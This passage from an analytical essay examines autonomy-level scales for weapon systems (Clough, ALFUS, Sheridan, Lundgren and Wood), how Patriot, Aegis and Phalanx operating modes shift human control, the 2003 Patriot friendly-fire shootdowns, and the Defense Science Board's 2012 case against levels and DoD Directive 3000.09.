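The objection is stronger against Clough's matrix, which adds the four OODA stages to his eleven levels for unmanned aircraft but keeps one level for each row. An aircraft fits a level neatly only if its abilities in all four columns match the same row. In the version that Williams and Scharre reprint, choosing targets first appears under Decide at level 8. An aircraft in that row also infers the intentions of friends and enemies and works with others towards a strategic goal. The Harpy chooses an individual radar to attack, which arguably puts it at level 8 for that one ability. Otherwise it resembles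 the aircraft at level 1, which flies a pre-planned mission using data loaded before take-off. The matrix gives no way to choose between 1 and 8, and a level in between would describe a different aircraft.

Reading each column as a separate scale does not easily fix the matrix either. The Act column has the same entry for levels 2, 3 and 4, in which the aircraft carries out by itself a tactical plan assigned by someone else. An evaluator using only that column could not tell the three levels apart. Clough seems to have written the columns to describe his levels more fully rather than to grade four functions independently.

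Proud and colleagues ran into the problem of combining scores while choosing a level for a single function. Their questionnaire for designers, which had 35 questions in the version for Decide, at first combined all the answers into one number. They came to see this as the tool's "one major flaw", because it mixed whether operators would trust the software with whether automating the function was worth the cost. The revised questionnaire gives a number for each, and the designers use the lower, since there is little point in building software that nobody trusts, however much money it would save. If operators would trust a function up to level 4 and the savings would justify level 6, the designers build it at level 4 or try to increase trust first.

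The team did not extend the rule to whole systems. In their view, one can describe a system by the levels of its functions, but not as autonomous or non-autonomous. They also warn that a 5 for Act does not have the same costs or training requirements as a 5 for Orient. Even the level for a single function was provisional, because the team had not yet calibrated the questionnaire. A result of 5 might not match level 5 in the table, and they used the results mainly to compare functions.

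Williams's remaining complaint is that these scales don't help define autonomy and confuse it with automation. In his terms, an automatic system follows fixed rules and always gives the same output for the same input, whereas an autonomous one might not. A level for the Act function covers both kinds. The difference would matter to an engineer testing the system, because unpredictable behaviour is harder to test. But Williams calls the distinction "almost irrelevant" to deciding how much human control is appropriate, so his complaint matters little in an argument about who controls a weapon.

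### Averaging in ALFUS

The ALFUS framework, which grew out of the NIST workshops, also grades the conditions in which a machine works. Huang and Messina (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II*, describe measurements along three axes: the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the environment and the machine's independence from humans. Tight time limits, rules of engagement and an active enemy make a mission more complex. Radio interference, bad weather and rough terrain do the same for an environment. Independence depends partly on how much of the mission plan the machine produces itself.

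According to Williams, evaluators break a mission into sub-tasks and give each one a score and a weight on each axis. They average the scores for the smallest sub-tasks, combine the result with the score at the next level up, and repeat this until they have a score for the whole mission.

ALFUS improves on the single-number scales because it lets evaluators state how much each sub-task counts, so others can see the weights and dispute them. It also has a rule for what counts as part of the system. NIST includes a ground control station in an unmanned system if the vehicle needs the station to achieve its goals. But NIST's definition of an unmanned system excludes missiles, rockets and artillery, so ALFUS was never meant to grade many of the weapons in this debate.

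Suppose two weapons are each scored from 0 to 10 for mission complexity, human independence and environmental complexity, and the three scores are averaged. An uncrewed aircraft that hunts for mobile missile launchers has a demanding mission, but a crew on the ground controls nearly everything it does, so it scores 9, 1 and 5. An unattended roadside munition that fires at the first heavy vehicle to pass has a simple mission and no supervision, so it scores 1, 9 and 5. Both average 5. An official who saw only the averages would not know that people decide when the aircraft fires but not when the munition does.

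Weights can separate the two, but their order then depends on the weights chosen, as with the guided munition and the sentry gun. ALFUS lets evaluators record their choice but gives no basis for judging which choice is right.

Averages also depend on the size of the steps between grades. A third weapon that scores (5, 5, 5) has the same average as the aircraft. But the aircraft's average rises to 6 if the steps above 5 are larger than those below, so that a 9 should count as 12, and falls to 4 if they are smaller and a 9 should count as 6. NIST concedes that the differences between successive levels may not be constant and may be partly subjective, so there is no firm reason to prefer an average of 5 to one of 4 or 6.

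NIST was aware of some of these problems. In a draft workshop report, Huang and Messina (2003) listed converting all the measurements to a zero-to-ten autonomy scale as a task. Four years later, NIST still allowed a weighted average of the three axes but called it "probably an over-simplified index". It reserved the term "autonomy level" for the independence axis and treated the other two as context. On that reading, the aircraft has level 1 and the roadside munition level 9, which is much closer to what people arguing about weapons want to know. However, a washing machine then gets a high level after all, and readers need the other two scores to see why that is unimpressive.

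Even the independence score is an average, so it can hide the same kind of difference among sub-tasks. Suppose a robot vehicle's mission has four equally weighted sub-tasks: driving, navigating, searching and firing. If the machine scores 9 on the first three and 1 on firing, its average is 7. If a person drives and the machine does the rest, including the firing, the scores are 1, 9, 9 and 9, and the average is again 7. Giving firing a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each changes the averages to 3.4 and 8.2. But an evaluator would choose such weights only after deciding that firing is what matters, and could then report the firing score alone.

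A high score for environmental complexity tends to reassure a worried reader, because the machine can cope with difficult surroundings, but a high score for independence may alarm the same reader, because nobody is checking what the machine does. An average adds the two together, so it is safer to keep them separate. NIST's own account of risk supports this, suggesting that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the machine can do, on any of the three axes. If a mission requires (5, 5, 5), the aircraft and the munition each fall short by 4 on one axis, although their averages match the requirement exactly.

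Williams does not separately list objections to scales like ALFUS that refer to context, and his view of autonomy as a relation between a machine and its surroundings partly supports such scales. His point about dividing up functions also seems to apply to them, because someone has to divide the mission into sub-tasks before anyone can score it. The axes also overlap, since NIST lists requirements for human independence among the things that can make a mission more complex. One change in the human's role could therefore affect two of the three scores.

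### A definition with a space for the level

A more recent proposal avoids averages. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft dated 3 November 2026, Lundgren and Wood argue that no single definition will suit every treaty, manual and academic debate. They start from a base definition close to the usual one, but worded to exclude people and animals and to include broken weapons. Users then add the details their purpose requires. One version describes a weapon "with autonomy of level n" in functions x, y and z, which it can carry out without human input at the time. Users can also specify whether the weapon's designers meant it to kill, whether it attacks people or objects, and whether it works in a swarm.

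Lundgren and Wood suggest dividing the functions according to the OODA loop or the steps of the US military's kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They point out that a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified is much less worrying than one that finds the target and leaves a person to track it. Naming the functions therefore matters as much as naming the level. A treaty could restrict autonomy in engaging people without restricting it in navigation.

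Grading each function separately avoids most of the central objection, because nobody has to combine a weapon's steering and its firing into one grade. But the proposed definition has only one level, n, for all the functions it lists, so it doesn't fit a weapon that searches at level 6 and fires at level 3. This could easily be fixed by writing a separate level beside each function, which would turn the definition into a function profile. The change would be in the spirit of the proposal, since Lundgren and Wood say that a system may have different levels in different functions.

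The words "without contemporaneous human input" cause more difficulty because they already specify much about human control, which limits what n can add. On Proud's scale for Act, a weapon at level 3 waits for human approval, so the definition excludes it. Levels 4 to 8 remain if a person's silence during the time for a veto does not count as input. Alternatively, n could measure something else, such as the machine's sophistication. Lundgren and Wood discuss levels of autonomy together with a machine's ability to change its internal states or rewrite its own programming, so they may intend n to measure both human control and sophistication. In that case, n combines two of the three dimensions that Scharre wanted to keep separate.

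They don't say how to measure n. Whoever writes the definition must follow it with an explanation of the levels, and a footnote refers readers to a mathematical treatment by Panos Antsaklis and to Williams's survey of levels. But the survey describes several conflicting scales, along with Williams's objections to them. On Proud's scale for Act, "level 4 in engagement" would mean that a person has a fixed time to veto. On Sheridan's scale, it would mean that the computer suggests one option and waits, and on the NATO industrial group's scale, that the machine can learn. A government could comply with a limit under one scale and break it under another without changing the weapon.

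Measuring a machine's level of autonomy by watching what it does might avoid some of these arguments. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) proposes such a method and reports that researchers disagree about what constitutes a level. For weapons, observing behaviour may not be enough. Two guns could fire at the same intruder at the same moment, one because an operator pressed a button and the other because its software had finished a countdown. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to see the controls and probably the code, which armed forces are unlikely to show to a rival.

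Lundgren and Wood could fairly reply that they set out to provide a template, and that the people who need a definition should agree on its terms. They think a definition of a man-made object should be judged mainly by its usefulness. A locally agreed scale for n might work well for a single procurement office or treaty. But if two bodies use the template separately, their definitions could match word for word, down to the same value of n, and still cover different weapons.

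## How a system's level changes during a mission

Grading each function separately still doesn't account for grades that change during a mission. On many weapons, the crew can choose an operating mode, a setting that changes which functions the machine performs unaided. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists three American defensive systems, Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, among weapons that can select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot, but only "under defined conditions". The crew controls many of those conditions, so Patriot's level depends on which mode it is in.

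Control can also pass from a person to a machine without anyone changing a setting. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, gives the example of the CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003. A person chooses a group of armoured vehicles, and an aircraft drops the bomb, which steers itself to the group and releases 40 small munitions. Each munition then selects its own vehicle. A single grade for targeting therefore has to blur the human and machine stages or ignore one of them.

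### Phalanx

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship against missiles and aircraft that have got past its other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15*, the gun can detect an approaching object, evaluate whether it is a threat, track it, fire at it and assess whether it has been destroyed, all without a person. The human is on the loop if somebody aboard can stop the gun in time, and otherwise out of the loop.

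An operator has little time to catch a mistake. The gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft and holds 1,550, so continuous fire would empty it in about 21 seconds. If the operator took ten seconds to realise that it was shooting at the wrong thing, it would have fired 750 rounds by then.

The current version can also engage small boats, helicopters and drones. Its manufacturer, RTX, says in *Last line of defense* that control stations let operators visually track and identify targets before engagement. Operators who do this take over part of the evaluation and tracking that the machine does alone against a missile. RTX does not say who then opens fire, but if an operator has to give the order, the human is in the loop. The same gun could therefore need one level for a missile and another for a speedboat a few minutes later.

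### Patriot and Aegis

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Hawley (2017) describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years' experience as an engineering psychologist. In both modes, the radar detects and classifies an object, and the crew adds what it knows from other sources. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can abort the missile in flight in either mode.

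On Sheridan's ten levels, semi-automatic mode is a 5 and automatic mode is a 6. Although the modes are only one level apart, Hawley considers supervising the machine a different kind of job from operating it. He also says automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence how it chooses engagements.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. In 1991, crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles because those engagements were too fast and complex for a person to direct, and the Army then came to rely on it. Patriot's usual level of autonomy had risen, although the system had included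 the automatic mode from the start.

Aegis is a warship's combat system whose radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*. In *Trust in the Machine*, a paper for the Naval War College, U.S. Navy commander Christi Montgomery (2019) explains that the crew writes if-then rules, called "doctrine statements", before a deployment. These rules classify a radar track by features such as its position, speed, altitude and reply to an identification signal. If the track seems hostile, Aegis can choose a weapon and launch it with no further human action.

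The Navy normally prevents this with the rules themselves and a keyed switch that disables the missile launchers. Montgomery classifies the human as in the loop when the switch disables the launchers and on the loop when it doesn't. Because the rules select tracks by their features, a crew could presumably let Aegis respond automatically to fast, low missiles and hold fire on everything else. That would fit what the Pentagon's Defense Science Board said in 2012, that a system can be at several levels at once.

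| System and setting | What has to happen before it fires | What a person can do to prevent or stop an attack | Loop category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic | The machine detects, evaluates and tracks a threat | Stop the gun, if there is time | On, or out if there is no time |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | An operator authorises the engagement | Withhold approval, or abort the missile in flight | In |
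| Patriot, automatic | The computer classifies a track as a threat and a launcher is ready | Halt the engagement, or abort the missile in flight | On |
| Aegis, launchers disabled | A person enables the launchers and permits the engagement | Withhold permission | In |
| Aegis, automatic response enabled | A track meets the conditions in the crew's rules | Monitor and interrupt | On |

### The Tornado

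Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry.

As the Tornado began its descent, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

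The crew checked the track by sending a friend-or-foe identification signal, but got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault its aircrew didn't know about, most likely a power failure. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through another battery, and they lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

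The computer also used the lack of a reply as one sign of a missile, so the crew's check repeated part of the computer's test and gave them little independent evidence. A call from headquarters saying that a Tornado was due on that route would have been independent evidence.

It isn't clear which level applied. The Ministry of Defence says that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that the human was in the loop. The Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, described the general operating protocol as "largely automatic", which suggests that the human was on the loop. From the correct level, a commander could have learned only whether the crew had to approve the shot or could merely stop it. The commander could not have learned about the broad criteria, the missing codes or the poor communications, all of which the inquiry listed as contributing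 to the accident.

The inquiry also listed "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters. A battery can be autonomous in this sense even if a person approves every launch. The remedy would have been a radio link rather than a switch to semi-automatic mode.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby. Nothing could then fire until somebody made a launcher ready, so in practice a human was in the loop.

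The system then displayed a ballistic missile track. Hawley says that there was no missile and that investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the missile's expected position, it searched with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18.

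The order moved the human from in the loop to on the loop, and the officer who gave it didn't realise. This is the strongest case for the objection that a system's level changes during a mission, because the change of level was part of the accident. The officer needed a clear warning that, once their launchers were ready, the batteries would fire unless someone stopped them. A level could have helped to provide that warning, though not a single level for Patriot as a whole.

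An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch and recommended reprimanding him for failing to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18. The power to abort certainly existed, but the board and Hawley disagree about whether anyone could have used it in the circumstances.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Within a few weeks the same weapon had gone from a largely automatic protocol to automatic mode with launchers on standby, and then to outside approval for every shot. There were no more missiles to shoot at after that, but Hawley thinks the last change effectively took Patriot out of action, because there is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile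 arrives.

### When a veto is usable

"On the loop" describes both an operator who watches live video of a suspected target for ten minutes and can call off the attack at any point, and one who sees a symbol on a screen and has a few seconds to do so. Both have a nominal veto, meaning the authority and a control to stop the weapon. A usable veto also requires enough time and some way to tell a wrong target from a right one without relying only on the computer's conclusion.

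The figures from 2003 show why the information operators have matters as much as the time. American Patriot units made eleven engagements, nine against real ballistic missiles and two that destroyed friendly aircraft. Suppose the operators had seen the same symbol each time and had no other information. If they had vetoed one engagement in five at random, they would on average have saved 0.4 aircraft and let 1.8 missiles through. Even unlimited time would not have helped them do better without information that distinguished the two mistakes from the other nine engagements.

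They also had reason to think the system reliable. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. Yet two of its eleven engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. Friendly aircraft so heavily outnumbered enemy missiles that even a small chance of error per flight could make a large share of engagements mistakes. An operator could watch thousands of flights pass without an error and still have good reason to doubt the next alarm. Two accidents are too few to estimate either error rate precisely.

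Crews had learned to trust the system. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles, but that the warnings did not reach training or operating procedures. An Army general asked him to investigate the crews' "absolute trust in automation", as the general called it. Hawley's team concluded that crews were biased towards following the machine's recommendations, and traced this to short training, rote drills and a culture that rewarded quick reactions. The Army later taught operators to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

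Hawley's evidence comes from inquiry documents, interviews and observation of training and tests. It plausibly explains why crews relied on the machine. But it doesn't measure how much less they would have relied on it with better training or another minute to decide, and nobody ran the same engagements with a better-informed crew for comparison.

The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the identification equipment, sharing information better among air defence systems and giving operators more oversight and control. It said this last change would require new software, displays and training. Only switching every battery to semi-automatic mode would have put a human in the loop without giving that person anything new to look at. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported on an Army briefing that recommended manual operation, but also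 called for robust communications and areas set aside in advance as safe for friendly aircraft.

Some lawyers think that people are never really out of the loop, because they control a weapon indirectly through choices made before an attack. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, answers that if a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, its operators and commanders are effectively out of the loop. He seems right about control over a particular attack, and his point also applies to weapons with reassuring labels. He quotes a Dutch air force officer on the F-35 fighter, whose computer combines sensor data that pilots of older jets had to interpret themselves. "Whether it's correct or not, I don't know," the officer said. The pilot still decides whether to shoot, but relies on the computer's interpretation of the data.

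More human control is not always safer. Montgomery illustrates how little time a crew may have to respond with a fictional Aegis destroyer that sails past a Chinese outpost with its launchers disabled, as is normal in peacetime. Supersonic missiles appear, the crew has less than five seconds after the alarm, and the ship is lost. People also misidentify targets. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard, which Work attributes to mental overload among the ship's commanders. He also cites an analysis of combat in Afghanistan that attributed about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces to misidentified targets, with people making most of those errors.

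Hawley accepts automatic operation against a mass missile attack, when operators could not keep up, but he objects to using it in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The best mode therefore depends on what is in the air, which is a good reason to give a weapon more than one mode and to avoid judging it by a single level.

### Giving each mode its own level

A defender of levels can reply that none of this requires abandoning them. One of Patriot's two modes could be level 5 and the other level 6. Work says that both Patriot and Aegis can quickly return from automatic to human control, and a manual could state the level before and after the switch. This is a good reply to the narrow claim that a system with several modes cannot have levels. It works when someone needs to know who has to act before the weapon fires and the people involved know the current settings. For example, a commander could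 forbid level 6 whenever friendly aircraft are nearby, and a crew would know how to comply.

However, the level has to cover every setting that affects firing, not only the mode. Before the F/A-18 was lost, "automatic" described both a Patriot battery that would fire immediately and one that could not fire because its launchers were on standby. Two settings with two positions each give four combinations to grade. Grading every combination is manageable for Patriot but would be harder for a ship whose crew can write different rules for different kinds of track.

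A complete list of settings would still not show whether the operators could use their veto. If the battery that shot down the Tornado had had its communications equipment and all its codes, its mode and level would have been the same, but the crew would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft. Describing the time and information available in each mode would make the description useful, but the level would contribute very little to it.

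It also matters whether a grade describes what a weapon can do or what it is doing now. The 2023 US directive on autonomy in weapons, which *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* quotes, takes the first approach. It applies the usual definition of an autonomous weapon even to weapons that operators can override. That makes sense for officials reviewing a design, because crews may eventually use any mode that engineers build in, as Patriot crews did with the mode they had originally been told to avoid. An officer on duty needs the second kind of grade to know whether making the launchers ready will also fire them.

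## Why Pentagon advisers recommended abandoning levels in 2012

The Pentagon's own advisers turned against levels partly because control can shift during a mission. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, reviewed many studies of levels that the Defense Department had funded. Its July 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, found the studies "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process" and recommended that the department stop using levels and adopt a different framework. The task force's co-chairs, Murphy and Shields (2012), put this advice first in their list of recommendations in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*.

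The task force wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy, and thought they were neglecting proven technology such as automatic take-off and landing. The department had asked it to find ways to use autonomy "more aggressively". It objected to levels as a tool for designing machines and planning their development. It wasn't proposing a legal definition of an autonomous weapon, so people who want to restrict such weapons can use some of its arguments but can't claim its support.

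### Levels as a plan for development

The armed services had turned levels into roadmaps, plans with milestones toward more autonomous vehicles. The Board saw the services, and even groups within one service, spend much time and money defining autonomy. It thought the competing definitions had confused developers, buyers and commanders. Most of the roadmaps appeared to rely on popular versions of Sheridan's list. As the Board understood it, the list was a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were sharing work at a given moment, but planners had mistaken it for a series of increasingly difficult steps, with the whole vehicle on one step at a time.

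This fits what the Army told the NIST workshop in 2003, when it wanted levels so that it could write requirements for its Future Combat Systems. But the Board's account is hard to check, because the passage arguing against levels names no study, roadmap or programme, and its only footnote is to a book that Sheridan published in 1992. The passage also describes Sheridan's early work as research for NASA, although writers usually trace the list to the 1978 report on undersea vehicles. Because the Board reviewed the services' plans, its account is good evidence that they were busy with levels, but weaker evidence of how any particular programme used them.

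### The Board's reasons

The most general complaint was that levels made people concentrate on the computer and neglect how it worked with the operator. On most scales, a vehicle's level rises when the computer does more. Suppose new software lets a drone follow vehicles by itself, but the operator can't see why it has chosen one vehicle over another. The drone has gone up a level, but the unit now needs a second person to check its choices.

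The Board says in general terms that programmers who think mainly about the machine neglect the displays and tools operators need to confirm that it is following the mission's priorities, and that operators without those tools don't trust it. That seems plausible, but the Board gives no case in which a level caused this failure. The complaint also fits Clough's scale better than Sheridan's, which is largely about how the computer and the human interact.

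The Board also thought that levels wrongly implied discrete steps of intelligence. It saw autonomy as a continuum, from a person making every decision to a person giving only high-level supervision. It appealed to cognitive science for this view but cited no work in the field. The objection is weak by itself, because people often divide continuous quantities into useful grades, as meteorologists do with hurricane wind speeds. A continuum would also still give each system a single place on one line.

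A better example appears elsewhere in the report. Planning software may find better routes than any person could, but nobody thinks of it as taking the initiative. Software that monitors a vehicle's condition may reroute signals on its own initiative without finding the best solution. The Board uses these cases to show that neither finding better solutions nor taking the initiative is enough to separate "autonomous" software from merely "smart" software. They also show why a ladder of intelligence is hard to build, since neither program is a step toward the other.

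The Board also objects that people and computers may share each function differently and that the sharing changes during a mission, whereas levels suggest that designers can build a vehicle to work at one level throughout. It says that research supports this but again cites none in that passage, though the mixed profiles of existing weapons and Patriot's changes of mode bear it out. The objection doesn't rule out grading one function at one moment, which is close to what the Board thought Sheridan had intended.

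The Board's most serious criticism was that roadmaps based on levels had produced machines with specific functions but little resilience. It called such designs "brittle", meaning they work well in the conditions their designers expected and badly in others. If a milestone requires a certain computer function, engineers build that function and may overlook less obvious ones that the mission also needs. The armed forces then fill the gaps with extra people and find it hard to give the machine a new job.

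The Board cites evidence that brittle designs exist: a 2006 book by David Woods and Erik Hollnagel on people and machines working together, and two works on friendly-fire deaths, one of which Hawley co-wrote about Patriot. Murphy and Shields list Woods as a member of the task force, so he was not an outside source. More importantly, none of this evidence shows that levels caused the brittleness. Patriot is also much older than the services' scales, so roadmaps built on those scales can't explain its original design.

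The Board offers other explanations for the trouble. The forces had rushed unmanned systems into war without enough training or support, and the department's methods of buying equipment suited hardware better than software. The Board doesn't compare programmes that planned by levels with similar programmes that didn't, so it can't establish how much harm the levels did.

The Board also worried that a scale ending at "fully autonomous" might lead commanders to imagine a machine acting without limits. It says in one place that the effort to define autonomy "may be contributing" to such fears and in another that levels do reinforce them, but it reports no survey of commanders. The Board replies to these fears that people supervise every system to some degree, and that there are no fully autonomous machines just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers. This holds only if supervision includes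 limits that engineers wrote into the software beforehand. A commander could accept this and still worry about a weapon that nobody can stop once it has started to attack.

### A Predator mission without levels

In place of levels, the Board proposed a "reference framework" as a starting point for the department to refine. Designers would ask who does each task at each echelon (layer of command), how that changes over the mission, and what the design gains and loses as a result. The table applies the first two questions to a Predator surveillance flight as an illustration, using tasks from the Board's general description.

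| Phase | Pilot and sensor operator | Section leader | Mission commander and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A person or the computer takes off | Software drafts a route and backup plans, and the leader chooses | The commander sets limits on what the computer may do |
| Main part of the flight | The computer flies between set points, and people operate the camera | Software warns that part of the plan is out of date, and the leader revises it | Staff assign aircraft to targets, mostly by hand |
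| End | The computer flies the aircraft back, and a person or the computer lands it | The leader confirms that the mission is complete | Software sorts the collected data, and analysts interpret it |

A single level for this mission would have to cover both a nearly automatic stretch of flight and mostly manual work at headquarters. A scale for vehicles would probably leave out the headquarters work. The Board found that designers had applied autonomy mainly to vehicles, while staff often matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand. It thought planning software could help them a great deal. Such software might change a mission more than a better autopilot would, without changing the aircraft's level.

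The Board then lists five trade-offs. It discusses the Predator by name under two of them.

- **Fitness** is the balance between the best performance in expected conditions and the ability to cope with surprises. Software that lands an aircraft very precisely in ordinary weather may fail after damage that nobody modelled.
- **Plans** can be efficient or thorough. A computer that saves effort by assuming the plan still holds may not notice when it no longer does.
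- **Impact** concerns whether to concentrate decisions in one unit or distribute them among several, which then have to coordinate.
- **Perspectives** means the balance between a close view of one place and a wide view of the battle. The Board says that the Predator's growing output of data required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot.
- **Responsibility** is about short-term and long-term goals, including which tasks people should hand over so that they can concentrate on the mission. Here the Board's example is the Predator's take-off and landing.

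Giving take-off and landing to the computer would change two entries in the table. The Board says that "30% of the costs of operating the Predator could be reduced" this way, which may mean a 30% saving or a smaller saving on tasks that make up 30% of the costs. Either way, a designer should ask what happens when the automatic landing fails, because much of the saving could disappear if the unit has to keep a trained pilot at the airfield for such failures.

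Its example for fitness concerns uncrewed aircraft in general. Planners had expected 20 continuous patrols, but demand rose to 85, and it wasn't unusual for 170 people to support one patrol. At 170 people each, 85 patrols would have required 14,450 people, compared with 3,400 for the original 20. The Board blames demands the system's designers hadn't planned for.

The report cites no source for any of these figures. They also show the problems caused by adding equipment or missions without planning for the people involved, which could happen with or without levels. The 5% figure doesn't prove that the other 95% was wasted, because commanders and analysts may have used it. The Predator case is more useful as an explanation of the framework than as evidence against levels.

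The framework does less than levels were supposed to do. It can't rank two contractors' proposals, and it has no rule for deciding how much resilience to give up for a cheaper landing. This is the weighting problem again, although the framework at least makes the choice explicit. The Board admitted that designers lacked a formal measure of brittleness, and Murphy and Shields asked for new ways to quantify resilience and the burden of coordination. The framework was also unfinished in small ways. For example, one list in the report roughly swaps the definitions of "impact" and "perspectives".

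Still, it suggests a better kind of milestone. Two soldiers often operated a small drone, one flying it and the other watching the video. The Board thought existing software could plan flights and point out objects of interest, letting one part-time operator handle several drones. A programme could aim to have one soldier search a given area with three drones, and test whether it had succeeded without anyone having to agree on the drones' level. But the department would have to write a separate milestone for each kind of mission, which is more work than asking for level 4.

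### What survived of the advice

The department took up the Board's framework more readily than its advice to drop levels. In *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, Bornstein (2015), who led the group that coordinated the Pentagon's autonomy research across the services, briefed an industry conference on that research. His slide on the Board's report listed the three parts of the framework but left out the call to abandon levels. The report's covering memo, sent to the under secretary for acquisition in July 2012, had also left it out, so a busy official could easily have missed the recommendation.

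His research plan nevertheless looks different from the roadmaps the Board had criticised. It groups the work under perception and reasoning, collaboration between people and machines, teams of machines, and testing. Its goals are capabilities for the near, middle or far term, such as better understanding of voice and gesture. Bornstein also wanted people and machines to be able to adjust "the level of authority and decision-making" during a mission, so he kept the word "level" but treated it as something that could change. The plan still kept some of the older thinking. One far-term goal was to gather evidence from the testing of "a fully autonomous system", even though he states on an earlier slide that neither people nor machines are truly autonomous.

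A second task force took up the subject in the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). Its executive summary mentions neither levels nor the 2012 framework. It urges the department to adopt autonomy faster and focuses mainly on whether people can justifiably trust the machines. The study sometimes uses "autonomous capabilities" instead of "autonomous systems", because no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense. Yet it also describes recent programmes as progressing from pre-programming and remote control to autonomous functionality, which is a short version of a single scale.

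The two reports define autonomy differently. In 2012 the Board counted any capability that people delegated to a machine as autonomous. In 2016 it excluded systems that follow fixed rules with no deviation, and required an autonomous system to compose and choose its own courses of action. A simple program that flies an aircraft through a fixed list of points would be autonomous under the 2012 definition but only automated under the 2016 one. The Board had hoped to end costly arguments over definitions, but dropping levels evidently wasn't enough.

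### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense issued its policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), four months after the Board's report. A 2017 amendment updated only titles and references. In January 2023, the department replaced the policy with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems", including weapons with a crew aboard.

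The directive sorts weapons by who selects and engages the targets. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* quotes the 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon, which is the usual one. A person selects the targets for semi-autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2023) gives remotely operated armed drones as an example.

These categories are compatible with the Board's advice because the two serve different purposes. Officials need the categories to decide which rules apply to a weapon, while engineers need something like the Board's framework to design it. Automating a Predator's take-off and landing might greatly change its costs and its crew's work, but it would still be semi-autonomous as long as people selected its targets. It would become an autonomous weapon if engineers let it choose and attack targets by itself, even if a pilot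 still landed it by hand. The Board had addressed its report to the under secretary responsible for buying equipment, whereas the policy office produced the 2023 directive.

The Board's remarks would work poorly as a legal definition. The Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to promise not to use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. If no machine is fully autonomous, as the Board maintained, such a promise would forbid nothing. Under the directive's definition of "autonomous", it would cover weapons that select and engage their own targets. The Board's statement may be good advice for designers who might overlook the operator, but lawyers can't use it to determine which weapons a contract covers.

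The directive does use the word "levels", but in a different sense. According to the Associated Press, it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Here "levels" means how much judgement people exercise, with no numbered scale. Officials must decide what is appropriate for a given weapon and use, which avoids the false precision of a grade but leaves them a lot of discretion.

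The 2023 revision kept this approach. In introducing an annotated copy, Scharre (2023) called the revision the first major policy update since 2012. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported for the Pentagon that the core of the directive was unchanged. Human Rights Watch, one of the Pentagon's main critics, also found no radical change, and considered the directive an inadequate answer to the ethical and legal concerns about autonomous weapons.

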